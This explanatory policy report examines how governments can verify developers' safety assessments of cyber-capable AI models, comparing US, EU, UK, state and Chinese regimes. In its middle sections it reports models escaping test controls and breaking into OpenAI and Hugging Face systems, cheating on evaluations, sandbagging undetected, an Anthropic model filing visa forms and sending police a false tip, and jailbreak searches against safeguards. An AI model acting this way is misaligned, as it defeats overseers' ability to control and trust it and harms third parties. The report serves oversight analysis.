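# How a government can check a developer's safety assessment of a cyber-capable AI model

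## What a developer decides when it calls a cyber-capable model safe to release

A *cyber-capable model* is an AI model that gives material help with finding weaknesses in computer systems, writing programs that exploit them, or repairing them, whether it works with a person or alone. Before releasing one, its developer tests what the model can do, adds safeguards against misuse, and concludes that the release is acceptably safe. This conclusion, the developer's *safety determination*, rests largely on the developer's own evidence, and the developer has a financial stake in the outcome. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes outside audits of the leading AI companies, argues that third parties are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", given how the practice has gone in other industries.

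Several public bodies now do some of the checking. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is the US Commerce Department's testing centre. It is a recently renamed part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models for the British government, and in July 2026 it published a joint study with CAISSI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). Under an executive order of June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, both sets the classified standard for "covered frontier models" and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier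 AI Safety* (2026) criticises giving the director both roles. The EU AI Office receives the safety policies of companies that have signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025).

### The links of a determination

A developer determines that a model is safe to release through a series of inferences. It tests the model's capabilities, compares the results with a threshold, applies safeguards, estimates the risk that remains, and then decides to release the model to certain users. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) is a useful example because it sets out the company's reasoning at every step for a family of three models, Sol, Terra and Luna.

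OpenAI began with capability tests. It gave Sol, the strongest of the three, a set of hard puzzles from security competitions, and Sol solved 96.7% of them. A more open-ended test, VulnLMP, was closer to real research. Sol received the source code of widely used, well-protected programs, including browsers, and searched for flaws over several days. It found credible flaws and turned some of them into partial exploits, but never produced a complete working attack.

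OpenAI then compared these results with its thresholds, the levels of capability at which it requires stronger safeguards. Its policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets two for cyber, High and Critical. A model is High if it automates attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or automates the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations. It is Critical if, without human help, it can build working exploits for previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a broad goal. OpenAI rated Sol High and cited the VulnLMP result as evidence that it had not reached Critical. OpenAI did no separate assessment to rule out Critical for Terra and Luna, reasoning that both are smaller and score lower on related tests.

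As safeguards, OpenAI trained the models to refuse prohibited requests, added classifiers that can interrupt an answer while the model is writing it, and set up monitoring that can lead to an account's suspension. To estimate the remaining risk, it described three catastrophes: an intrusion into industrial control systems, a self-spreading exploit in widely installed software, and a multi-billion-dollar break-in at international banks. It argued that serious misuse takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, so an attacker who needs a fresh jailbreak (a way of getting help that the safeguards should block) for each exchange could not succeed with reasonable effort. OpenAI's concern was the universal jailbreak, which works across many requests. On this basis, the company declared its safeguards sufficient for general release and reserved the most sensitive cyber functions for vetted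 security professionals.

A Critical rating would not by itself have stopped the release. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model at that level, and its *Safety overview* (2026) justified the launch by citing strengthened protections. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reported that the company did the same with GPT-6.2 in November. The capability tests deserve a reviewer's closest reading when a model is below a threshold, because the case for release then rests largely on what the model cannot do. Above the threshold, the case depends almost entirely on the safeguards.

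### True numbers, wrong conclusion

Any link can fail while every figure in the assessment stays correct.

The result of a capability test depends partly on how long the developer lets the model try. A developer might let its model attack a simulated network for two hours at a time and report no successes, while a criminal group that runs the same model for a week gets in. The result can also depend on what the tester counts as a success. OpenAI reported that METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete on their own, caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating so often, for instance by exploiting bugs in the test environment, that METR declined to treat its own measurement as robust.

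Thresholds fail in a different way, by leaving out attacks that matter. Suppose a company's threshold counts only attacks on hardened targets, and its model fails at all of those but can easily break into the networks of ordinary hospitals. The company can accurately report that the model is below the threshold, even though the hospitals are still at risk. OpenAI evidently saw this gap, since it designed its GPT-5.6 safeguards partly against small groups that attack poorly defended targets in bulk.

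OpenAI tested its safeguards with an automated search for universal jailbreaks that used over 700,000 hours of computing. The best jailbreak from the search succeeded on 10% of tasks in a cyber benchmark at first and on none after repairs, but that result covers only one attack. UK AISI tested the safeguards with inside information that an ordinary attacker would lack, and found universal jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block those specific jailbreaks before launch, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

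Estimates of remaining risk usually go wrong because they rest on an assumption that nobody measured. Suppose a filter blocks one in ten harmful requests, and an attack succeeds only if 100 requests in a row get through. If the filter blocks each request independently of the others, the attacker's chance of success is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. But if one wording gets past the filter every time, the attacker's chance of success is the chance of finding that wording. Tests on harmful requests that don't use it would measure a 10% block rate in both cases, so they can't show whether the blocks are independent.

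When a developer decides to release a model, its safety tests may not cover every version in use. The developer may have experts attack the public version for months, then also supply security firms with a version that refuses less. If a thief steals one firm's login, the thief gets a version that those months of testing did not cover. A conclusion can also become misleading within days or weeks, as Brundage and colleagues point out, because developers keep adjusting their models and the software around them. They want every finding to state its assumptions and to expire when a key assumption no longer holds.

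### Sufficiency, and the questions a reviewer can ask

An assessment is *sufficient* if its evidence would have revealed an unacceptable risk if there were one. (OpenAI uses the word differently, for safeguards that reduce risk far enough.) Let D be the claim that the release carries an unacceptable risk, and let E be the reassuring evidence. The assessment is sufficient only if P(E | D), the probability of seeing E when D is true, is small.

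How much a developer's report of "passed all tests" should reassure a reviewer depends on how likely a dangerous release would be to pass. In an invented example, a reviewer starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that a release is dangerous, and a safe release would always pass. If a dangerous one would also pass half the time, a pass lowers the reviewer's estimate only to about 11%. If a dangerous one would pass one time in twenty, the estimate falls to about 1%.

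Sufficiency is harder for a reviewer to judge than whether the developer followed its own policy or whether its results are accurate. Brundage and colleagues make a similar distinction between verifying a company's claims and judging its practices against its policies, the law and industry best practice.

Developers' safety policies are often so loose that a reviewer learns little from finding that a developer fully complied with its own. Stelling and colleagues scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the highest was 34%. Companies wrote that they "may consider" significant steps such as pausing development, wording that is hard to violate. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept.

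Accuracy is easier to check, since a reviewer can rerun tests and read the logs. But even if the results are accurate and the developer applied its policy faithfully, the tests may still have been incapable of catching the danger.

Events in July 2026, the month OpenAI published the GPT-5.6 card, illustrate that possibility. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes how its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, got round the controls that kept them off the internet during internal cyber tests. They then broke into OpenAI's own research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident suggests that a puzzle score or a hunt for browser flaws was poor preparation for models breaking into real systems to solve a test. It does not refute OpenAI's rating of Sol, because a more capable, unreleased model was responsible for much of the activity and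 OpenAI had reduced the models' cyber refusals for the tests. The card already contained signs of the behaviour. UK AISI had seen Sol attempt to cheat in 12% of samples in its cyber tests, and on one impossible task the model ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert at the institute. Those results were accurate, but they did not change OpenAI's conclusion about release.

A model may also distort the evidence by underperforming on purpose, a behaviour known as sandbagging. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, when instructed to sandbag, could do so without its monitors noticing. The company stressed that these findings came largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. Even so, a low score is weaker evidence of inability if the model could have hidden a higher one.

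### Why cyber capability is hard to judge

Defenders and attackers both need to find a flaw before they can fix or exploit it. Researchers used GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI offers to selected defenders, to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, and the browser's maker has begun to ship fixes. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that researchers used the same model to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. A security team may write an exploit to prove that a flaw is serious, so the number of exploits doesn't show whether the model was put to good or bad use.

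This means that excessive caution also does harm. Infobae reported that when OpenAI tightened the default limits on GPT-6.2, it conceded that they would obstruct some legitimate research and that the new models were less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. OpenAI had defended the broad release of GPT-5.6 by arguing that its models were better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks on hardened targets, which gave defenders an advantage that might shrink. Eight weeks later it said that GPT-6 Astra, with the right tools and access, could find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems with nobody guiding each step. Because the balance between attack and defence can change, an argument that relies on it needs to state the date it applies to.

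Harm also depends on how well the targets are protected. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, ran GPT-5.6 Sol against current software and hardware at four levels of difficulty. Sol succeeded on 5 of 44 easy challenges, 10 of 77 medium ones, 4 of 67 hard ones and none of the 9 hardest. Its overall rate, just under 10%, mostly reflects the mix of targets that Irregular chose. Results from a simulated network, or *cyber range*, depend on the choice of targets in the same way. After two OpenAI models broke through UK AISI's hardest range late in 2026, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. He also observed that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*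 reported. The result could therefore overstate or understate real-world harm.

A test result also depends on *elicitation*, meaning the tools, prompts, training and computing budget that a tester uses to draw out a model's best performance. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) noted that better software around the model, a bigger budget or a human steering it could all have improved the result on the British range. UK AISI therefore presented its findings as a minimum, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. OpenAI now publishes curves of performance against effort instead of single scores. A curve is less misleading than a single score, but it still stops where the tester's budget ran out, and a hostile state may have a larger budget.

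### Model M

Model M is an AI model invented for this report, as are its developer and all its figures. The example shows what a reviewer can and cannot conclude from a typical set of claims.

The developer has tested Model M on a cyber range and reports no success in 10 attempts. Outside experts have spent 1,000 hours attacking the model's safeguards, and the developer reports that they found no universal jailbreak. The developer has concluded that Model M is safe for general release and plans to release it in 30 days.

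Even if both figures are true, a reviewer would need to know more about the tests behind them. The 10 attempts belong to the capability link, and their meaning depends on how long each attempt ran, what tools the model had, how well defended the network was, and whether the model's refusals were switched off. The developer has not yet disclosed these details. The 1,000 hours belong to the safeguards link. There a reviewer would want to know how skilled the experts were, how much they could see of the filters they were attacking, and whether they had the version that the public will get. The developer has set a release date based on two reassuring results, without estimating the remaining risk, so the state has 30 days to find out whether a dangerous Model M would have produced the same results.

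## What governments may demand, and when

Model M's developer plans to release it in 30 days. What a government can do in that time varies by jurisdiction and, in several countries, depends on whether the developer cooperates. US federal agencies can generally test the model only with the developer's consent. California can demand reports but has no right to test the model. The European Commission can demand documents and access to the model, and can require its withdrawal, but these powers are easier to use after release than before. Britain relies on agreements with developers. China requires developers to file a security assessment before a public launch, but the assessment mostly concerns what a chatbot may say.

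### The voluntary federal review

The main US instrument is the White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave federal agencies 60 days to build a classified process for testing "advanced cyber capabilities". The NSA director relies on this process to designate covered frontier models.

The order also told the agencies to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model it is still building would count as covered. If it would, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners. The partners get the model early so they can use it to protect critical infrastructure.

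The government has at most 30 days with the model before the partners get it, and they may get it well before the public release. Suppose Model M's developer plans to release it publicly in 30 days and to give it to security firms ten days earlier. Even if the government gets access today, it will have only 20 days before other outsiders start using the model.

The order does not let the government stop a release. It expressly authorises no mandatory licensing or preclearance, and it sets no penalty for a developer that declines to take part or ignores the government's findings. Wilson Sonsini, a US law firm, notes that the government has no deadline for telling a developer whether its model is covered and will share its assessments only "as appropriate". The firm adds that a developer has little chance of contesting a designation, because the record is classified and the order defines no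 standard. In the *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026), Rep. Josh Gottheimer's office called the order a step in the right direction but said its voluntary nature "lacks real teeth".

In early August, a White House official said the agencies had finished the framework on time (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The text is still unpublished, so outsiders can't tell how long a review lasts in practice or what happens after a bad result.

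CAISSI offers a second, older and less secret route. On 5 May 2026, while it was still called CAISI, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate models before and after their public release. *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (Carvao, 2026) reports that it had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The agreements also benefit developers, since CAISSI's earlier work with Anthropic and OpenAI uncovered vulnerabilities that the companies then patched. But Carvao warns that early government testing becomes risky without statutory limits, clear standards, timelines and a right of appeal. The federal arrangements lack most of these, which can hurt the public and also developers, who can't plan around a review that has no fixed length.

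Federal agencies have compulsory powers under older laws. The Biden administration used the Defense Production Act, a law about industrial supply in emergencies, to make developers hand over information about their models, and Wilson Sonsini notes that the president could do so again. The June order also leaves export controls untouched. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department used those controls in the same month to require licences for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Congress did not write either law to review a developer's safety determination, so neither specifies what evidence a reviewer should see.

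### The White House Accord and the October demand for incident reports

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for advanced AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company promises to monitor what its models can do and whether they unexpectedly break into systems, both during training and after release. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an external auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent committee of the company's board receives both sets of findings. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement does not name a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method.

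The Accord could improve the evidence behind a safety determination, but it gives the state no new way to see that evidence. The auditor reports to the company's board. A government that wanted the auditor's findings on Model M would have to ask for them, and the company could refuse.

The signatories met administration officials on 3 December to set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to form their internal teams and hire their auditors by 31 December 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same date. For now, each company decides what its controls must achieve, and an auditor hired in December may start work before the minimum standards exist.

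The closest thing to a federal order came on 9 October, when the Super Intelligence Force, a White House body led by the Director of National Intelligence, said that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair the harm. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) printed the full statement, which calls the process "not optional". The statement responded to incidents that Anthropic had discovered in late September and reported to the government. An Anthropic model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the State Department's website. Police in Philadelphia said that an Anthropic model had also sent them a false tip about a homicide.

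However, the statement cites no statute or regulation and doesn't define an incident, and Curi and colleagues found nothing in it about penalties or enforcement. It is safer to read it as a political demand than as a legal duty. A company would still be unwise to ignore it, because the force's co-chairs include the head of the Federal Trade Commission, which has its own enforcement powers. The demand concerns things that have already gone wrong, so it would give the government no view of Model M before release unless Model M had misbehaved in testing.

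### Bills before Congress

The American AI Security Act would require developers to accept government checks that now need their consent. Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, announced the bill in September and introduced it on 10 November 2026 with the Republican Mike Lawler. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, a developer would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before first releasing it or deploying it after a substantial modification. The developer would also have to provide information about the model's training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days to look for capabilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help someone build chemical, biological or radiological weapons. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reports that this period could be extended once, by 30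 days. The developer could then generally deploy the model only if it carried out the NSA's recommendations.

If the government misses its deadline, though, the developer may deploy anyway. This protects companies from agency delays, but it also makes the strength of the review depend on staffing. Suppose six developers each submit a new or substantially modified model every two months, for a total of 36 reviews a year. A team that needs 30 days per model can finish about 12 a year, so the NSA would need three teams working continuously. With two teams, 12 models a year could be deployed without a completed review. If every review needed the extension, the NSA would need six teams.

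The definition of a substantial modification would also matter a great deal, since developers adjust their models so often. A broad definition would give reviewers more work than they could handle, while a narrow one would let a developer change its safeguards after the review without going through another. The bill leaves the detailed rules to the Commerce Department.

Another bill puts the burden of proof on the government. Mehr News Agency's *تلاش آنتروپیک برای دخالت در قانونگذاری هوش مصنوعی*, a Persian report that relays Reuters and Politico, says the Commerce Department would have to ask a judge to halt a model, and no department could suspend one by itself. The danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, involve either more than $1 billion in damage or death or injury to more than 50 people, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's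 controls. Independent evaluators would examine developers periodically and would have 72 hours after an evaluation to report an immediate danger to the department. An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the bill took up proposals the company had made earlier in the year.

The two bills would treat weak evidence, such as Model M's 10 cyber-range attempts, very differently. Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA could run its own tests while the release waited. Under the rival bill, the government would need to show a judge that a catastrophe was imminent, and an uninformative test would not help it do so. The poorer the developer's tests, the harder it would be to stop the release under that bill, unless the independent evaluators had found the danger themselves. But a judge would protect developers from an agency that blocked releases on a hunch or for political reasons, and the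 NSA's classified standard offers no such protection.

Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, one of its sponsors. The FRONTIER Act, a separate bill, would make large developers publish transparency reports and undergo independent audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. It grew out of a longer draft, the Great American AI Act, whose main duties closely tracked laws that states had already passed, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found.

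All these bills lapse unless they pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act's Democratic author is already rewriting it to expand incident reporting and override only weaker state laws. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants Congress to go further and let the government halt deployment of models that pose a catastrophic risk.

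### State laws: publishing, reporting and auditing

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Ziosi (2026) explains in *Trust but Verify* that the law relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, because they have most of the technical expertise, while public bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks.

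SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heavier duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must publish a report summarising their risk assessments and the extent to which outsiders took part. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives the state's attorney general grounds to act against a dishonest safety determination. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold.

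Separately, California requires developers to report a critical safety incident to its Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and to alert an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the office a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, every three months or on another agreed schedule. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter general deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents.

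A cyber reviewer would find SB 53's definitions narrow. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Its cyberattack clause covers only attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. A criminal group that used Model M to write exploits and then directed the break-ins itself would probably fall outside that clause, however much it stole. The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow, because most of its categories require injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. The July break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it could qualify only under the category for models that deceive their developer to get around its controls.

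SB 53 does not require developers to be audited. Two other California bills, in their 2025 versions, would have regulated those who check the models: AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, and SB 813 would have had the state recognise private bodies to certify developers' models. Neither version would have let California delay a model's release. Publication, incident reports and audits give the public different evidence, and a developer can fully comply with publication and reporting requirements even if nobody outside the company has tested its model.

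### The European Union's powers

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission the strongest powers of any regime described here. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure, and the Commission can also designate smaller models. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will, which can be well before release. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026 and apply wherever the developer is based, as long as it puts the model on the European market.

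Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission can demand the documents the Act requires developers to keep, along with any further information it needs to assess compliance. If that information is insufficient, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, especially after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The developer must then provide access, through a software interface or by other technical means, and the Commission may ask for the source code. Article 93 lets the Commission require a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk that an evaluation has revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

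The Act sets no fixed time for any of these steps. The Commission sets a deadline in each request for information, and may open a dialogue with the developer before sending one. Thirty days would be a short time to request information, receive an answer, carry out an evaluation and order restrictions on Model M, particularly since the Act refers to withdrawing or recalling a model, which fits one already on sale.

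The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models gives regulators some of the evidence earlier. The code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Cyber offence is one of four risks that every signatory must assess for its most capable models. A signatory must give a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the time it puts a model on the market. It can take up to 15 more working days if it acts in good faith and supplies an interim report. The Model Report contains the developer's case that the remaining risk is acceptable, which is close to the safety determination itself. But the AI Office may receive the report on the day of release, and the developer does not have to wait for an answer.

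### Agreement in Britain, filing in China

No statute lets UK AISI demand a model, set a deadline or block a release, so it can see only what developers offer. That access can still be deep. The institute had inside information when it tested GPT-5.6's safeguards, and a law that guaranteed access only to the public version might have produced weaker evidence. The weakness of relying on voluntary access is that a developer can choose which model to submit and when, and could withdraw after a result it dislikes. Developers also have less reason to take part the more they have to hide.

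China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers of services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people to carry out security assessments and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China before release. Carvao describes this requirement as part of a system tied to information control. The providers largely assess themselves, using a 2024 technical standard that lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates socialist values, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, infringement of people's rights, and unreliable answers in specialised uses. At least 90% of a model's sampled answers must be acceptable, and it must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse.

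None of these figures measures whether a model can find or exploit a software flaw, so a highly cyber-capable model could pass the Chinese assessment and a chatbot with no hacking ability could fail it by discussing politics. The rules also leave out models that a company uses only internally or does not offer to the public in China. The rules show that a state can require a filing before release, but they offer little guidance on checking a cyber safety determination.

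### What the powers miss

Most of these regimes focus on the period around a model's release, but a cyber-capable model can do damage before then. A review that began 30 days before release would have come too late for the Hugging Face break-in, which involved an unreleased model and happened during internal tests. California's quarterly summaries cover internal use, and the Accord's controls apply during training. The draft Great American AI Act would also have required large developers to explain how they decide on internal use. None of these would have given an outside reviewer the right to test the model before the developer's own staff began using it.

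Triggers based on computing power can miss small models trained specifically to exploit software. Such a model could fall below both the Californian and the European thresholds, though the European Commission could still bring it under the European rules by designating it. The June order avoids this problem by using a direct measure of cyber capability. However, the test is classified, so developers have to ask the government whether a model is covered, whereas they can count computing operations themselves.

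Governments have less influence over foreign developers. The Accord's signatories are all American companies, and a Chinese developer has little reason to offer the NSA an unreleased model. A government can instead restrict the use of foreign models. The CHINA FIREWALL Act, which Gottheimer introduced on 1 October, would bar Chinese-developed open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, from US government devices. That may protect government computers from a compromised model, but it wouldn't stop a criminal from using the same model against a hospital. Governments can also test a foreign model once it is public, as CAISI and UK AISI did with the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July.

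When a model is downloadable, a review after release can inform defenders but can't undo the release. Even if the Commission ordered the developer to withdraw the model and the developer obeyed at once, copies would remain on thousands of computers. People with a copy can also remove its safeguards. For these models, a review before release is therefore far more useful than one afterwards, and the developer's capability tests matter more than its filters.

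Downloadable models also limit what a state gains by delaying a closed one, which users can reach only through the developer's servers. If an equally capable open model appears a few months later, the delay gives defenders only those months. In December 2025, UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the gap between the best open and closed models at four to eight months. That estimate is a year old and covers AI capability in general, so the gap on cyber tasks may be shorter or longer. If it is roughly right, a 30-day review takes up between an eighth and a quarter of the head start, and the 60 days that the American AI Security Act allows would take up between a quarter and a half. A reviewer can reduce this loss by letting trusted defenders use the model during the review.

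### Model M under each regime

Suppose Model M's developer is a large American company that used more than 10²⁶ operations to train it, sells in California and the EU, and has signed the EU's code. The US government can ask for up to 30 days with the model, but the developer can refuse. California will receive a public report on release day and may already have a summary of the risks from internal use. The Commission should have known about the model for some time, because the developer had to notify it. The Commission can also demand the missing details of the 10 cyber-range attempts today. If the American AI Security Act were law, the developer could submit the model now and still release it on schedule, unless the NSA used its extension, which would move the earliest release date to day 60.

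| Regime | What triggers it | What the state may demand | Deadline | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, June 2026 | Developer volunteers a model; NSA director designates it | Nothing without consent; access if the developer offers it | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | No |
| CAISSI agreements | Agreement with the developer | What the agreement provides | None in statute | No |
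| White House Accord, September 2026 | Company signs | Nothing directly; auditors report to the company's board | Auditor by 31 December 2026; minimum standards by 31 January 2027 | No |
| American AI Security Act (proposed) | First release or substantial modification of a covered model | Model access; information on training, safety tests and deployment plans | 30 days, plus a possible 30 | Yes, unless the government misses its deadline |
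| California SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ training operations; heavier duties above $500 million revenue | Published framework and model report; incident reports; summaries of internal risk | Model report at release; incidents in 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | No; fines only |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53 | Published framework; incident reports | Incidents in 72 hours; in force from 1 January 2027 | No; fines only |
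| EU AI Act and code of practice | Over 10²⁵ training operations, or designation | Documents, model access, source code; Model Report from signatories | Notification in two weeks; Model Report at release, or up to 15 working days later | Can restrict, withdraw or recall; hard to use before release |
| United Kingdom | Agreement with UK AISI | What the developer offers | None in statute | No |
| China's 2023 rules | Public service that could shape opinion or mobilise people | Security assessment and filing | Before public launch | Yes, but mainly over content |

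## Who does the review: agencies, auditors and resident examiners

The power to examine Model M achieves little unless competent, independent people use it. A government can run its own laboratory, as the United States and Britain do with CAISI and UK AISI. It can also recognise private auditors and rely on their findings, or station examiners inside the company, as banking and nuclear regulators have done for decades.

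| Arrangement | Who pays | Who appoints the reviewer | What the reviewer sees | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government laboratory | Taxpayers | The government | The model, plus whatever the developer offers or the law compels | Too few staff; political pressure |
| Recognised private auditor | Usually the company under review | Usually the company, from a list the state approves | Internal records and staff, on agreed terms | Leniency towards a client |
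| Resident examiner | Usually the industry, through fees | The regulator | Daily work, internal systems and staff | Growing too close to the company; slowness to act |

In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared ways of making AI developers protect their models from theft and misuse, drawing on seven US compliance regimes, including those for the nuclear and chemical industries. They expected compulsory government standards, with inspections and government break-in tests, to produce the most security but place the heaviest burden on industry. Industry-led certification would cost companies less but would be voluntary. A review of safety determinations involves much the same trade-off.

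### Government laboratories

A government laboratory can run the same test on every company's model without relying on developers' fees, but it needs its own money and staff. According to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, which implies roughly $80 million for UK AISI. The British institute has reported more than 100 technical staff.

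If CAISI spent its entire $10 million annual budget on 36 reviews, the yearly number in the earlier NSA example, it would have only about $278,000 for each. OpenAI's search for GPT-5.6 jailbreaks took 700,000 hours of computing, which would cost $1.4 million at an assumed $2 per hour, or about five times as much.

CAISI has also struggled to keep a director. Its first, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, as CNA reported in *US AI Safety Institute director leaves role*. In April 2026 the White House asked a new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign days after he started. Some officials attributed this to the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST, CAISI's parent body,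 is now also acting director.

The same Wall Street Journal report, from June 2026, was the first account of the halt in publication. Administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told the centre to stop publishing model assessments while agencies carried out the June executive order. Officials also had it take down its announcement of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Testing continued inside the government. The joint study with UK AISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3 still came out in July, but AP reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

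AP also reported, citing two former officials who spoke anonymously, that officials had asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISSI more influence and money. Both could happen. In the meantime, a developer can still learn something from a CAISSI test, but if the results are not published, the public cannot tell whether they were good or bad.

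UK AISI has money and staff, and it publishes findings about American models, but it cannot compel anyone to submit one. A laboratory with UK AISI's resources and the European Commission's legal powers would be stronger than any that exists today.

### What delegation did to the 737 MAX

A regulator with too few staff can authorise a company's own employees to do some of the regulator's checking. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does this with Boeing. Boeing chooses and pays the employees, who act for the FAA when they decide whether a design meets FAA rules. When Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, about 1,500 of its employees worked in this programme, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. The FAA at first delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

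The aircraft had a new software function, MCAS, that could push its nose down without the pilot's command. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. False sensor readings set it off on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

Several inquiries examined how the review had missed the danger. Boeing had first presented MCAS as a mild function for rare, high-speed conditions. In 2016 it extended the function to low speeds and raised the limit on how far it could move the horizontal tail at a time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that key FAA certification engineers did not know about the change. A panel of aviation authorities from several countries concluded that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, so its engineers could not judge the function as a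 whole.

Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react to a false activation within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and judged the outcome catastrophic. The House transportation committee found that four Boeing employees authorised to represent the FAA knew of this result, but found no evidence that any of them had told the agency. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of the authorised employees who responded perceived undue pressure.

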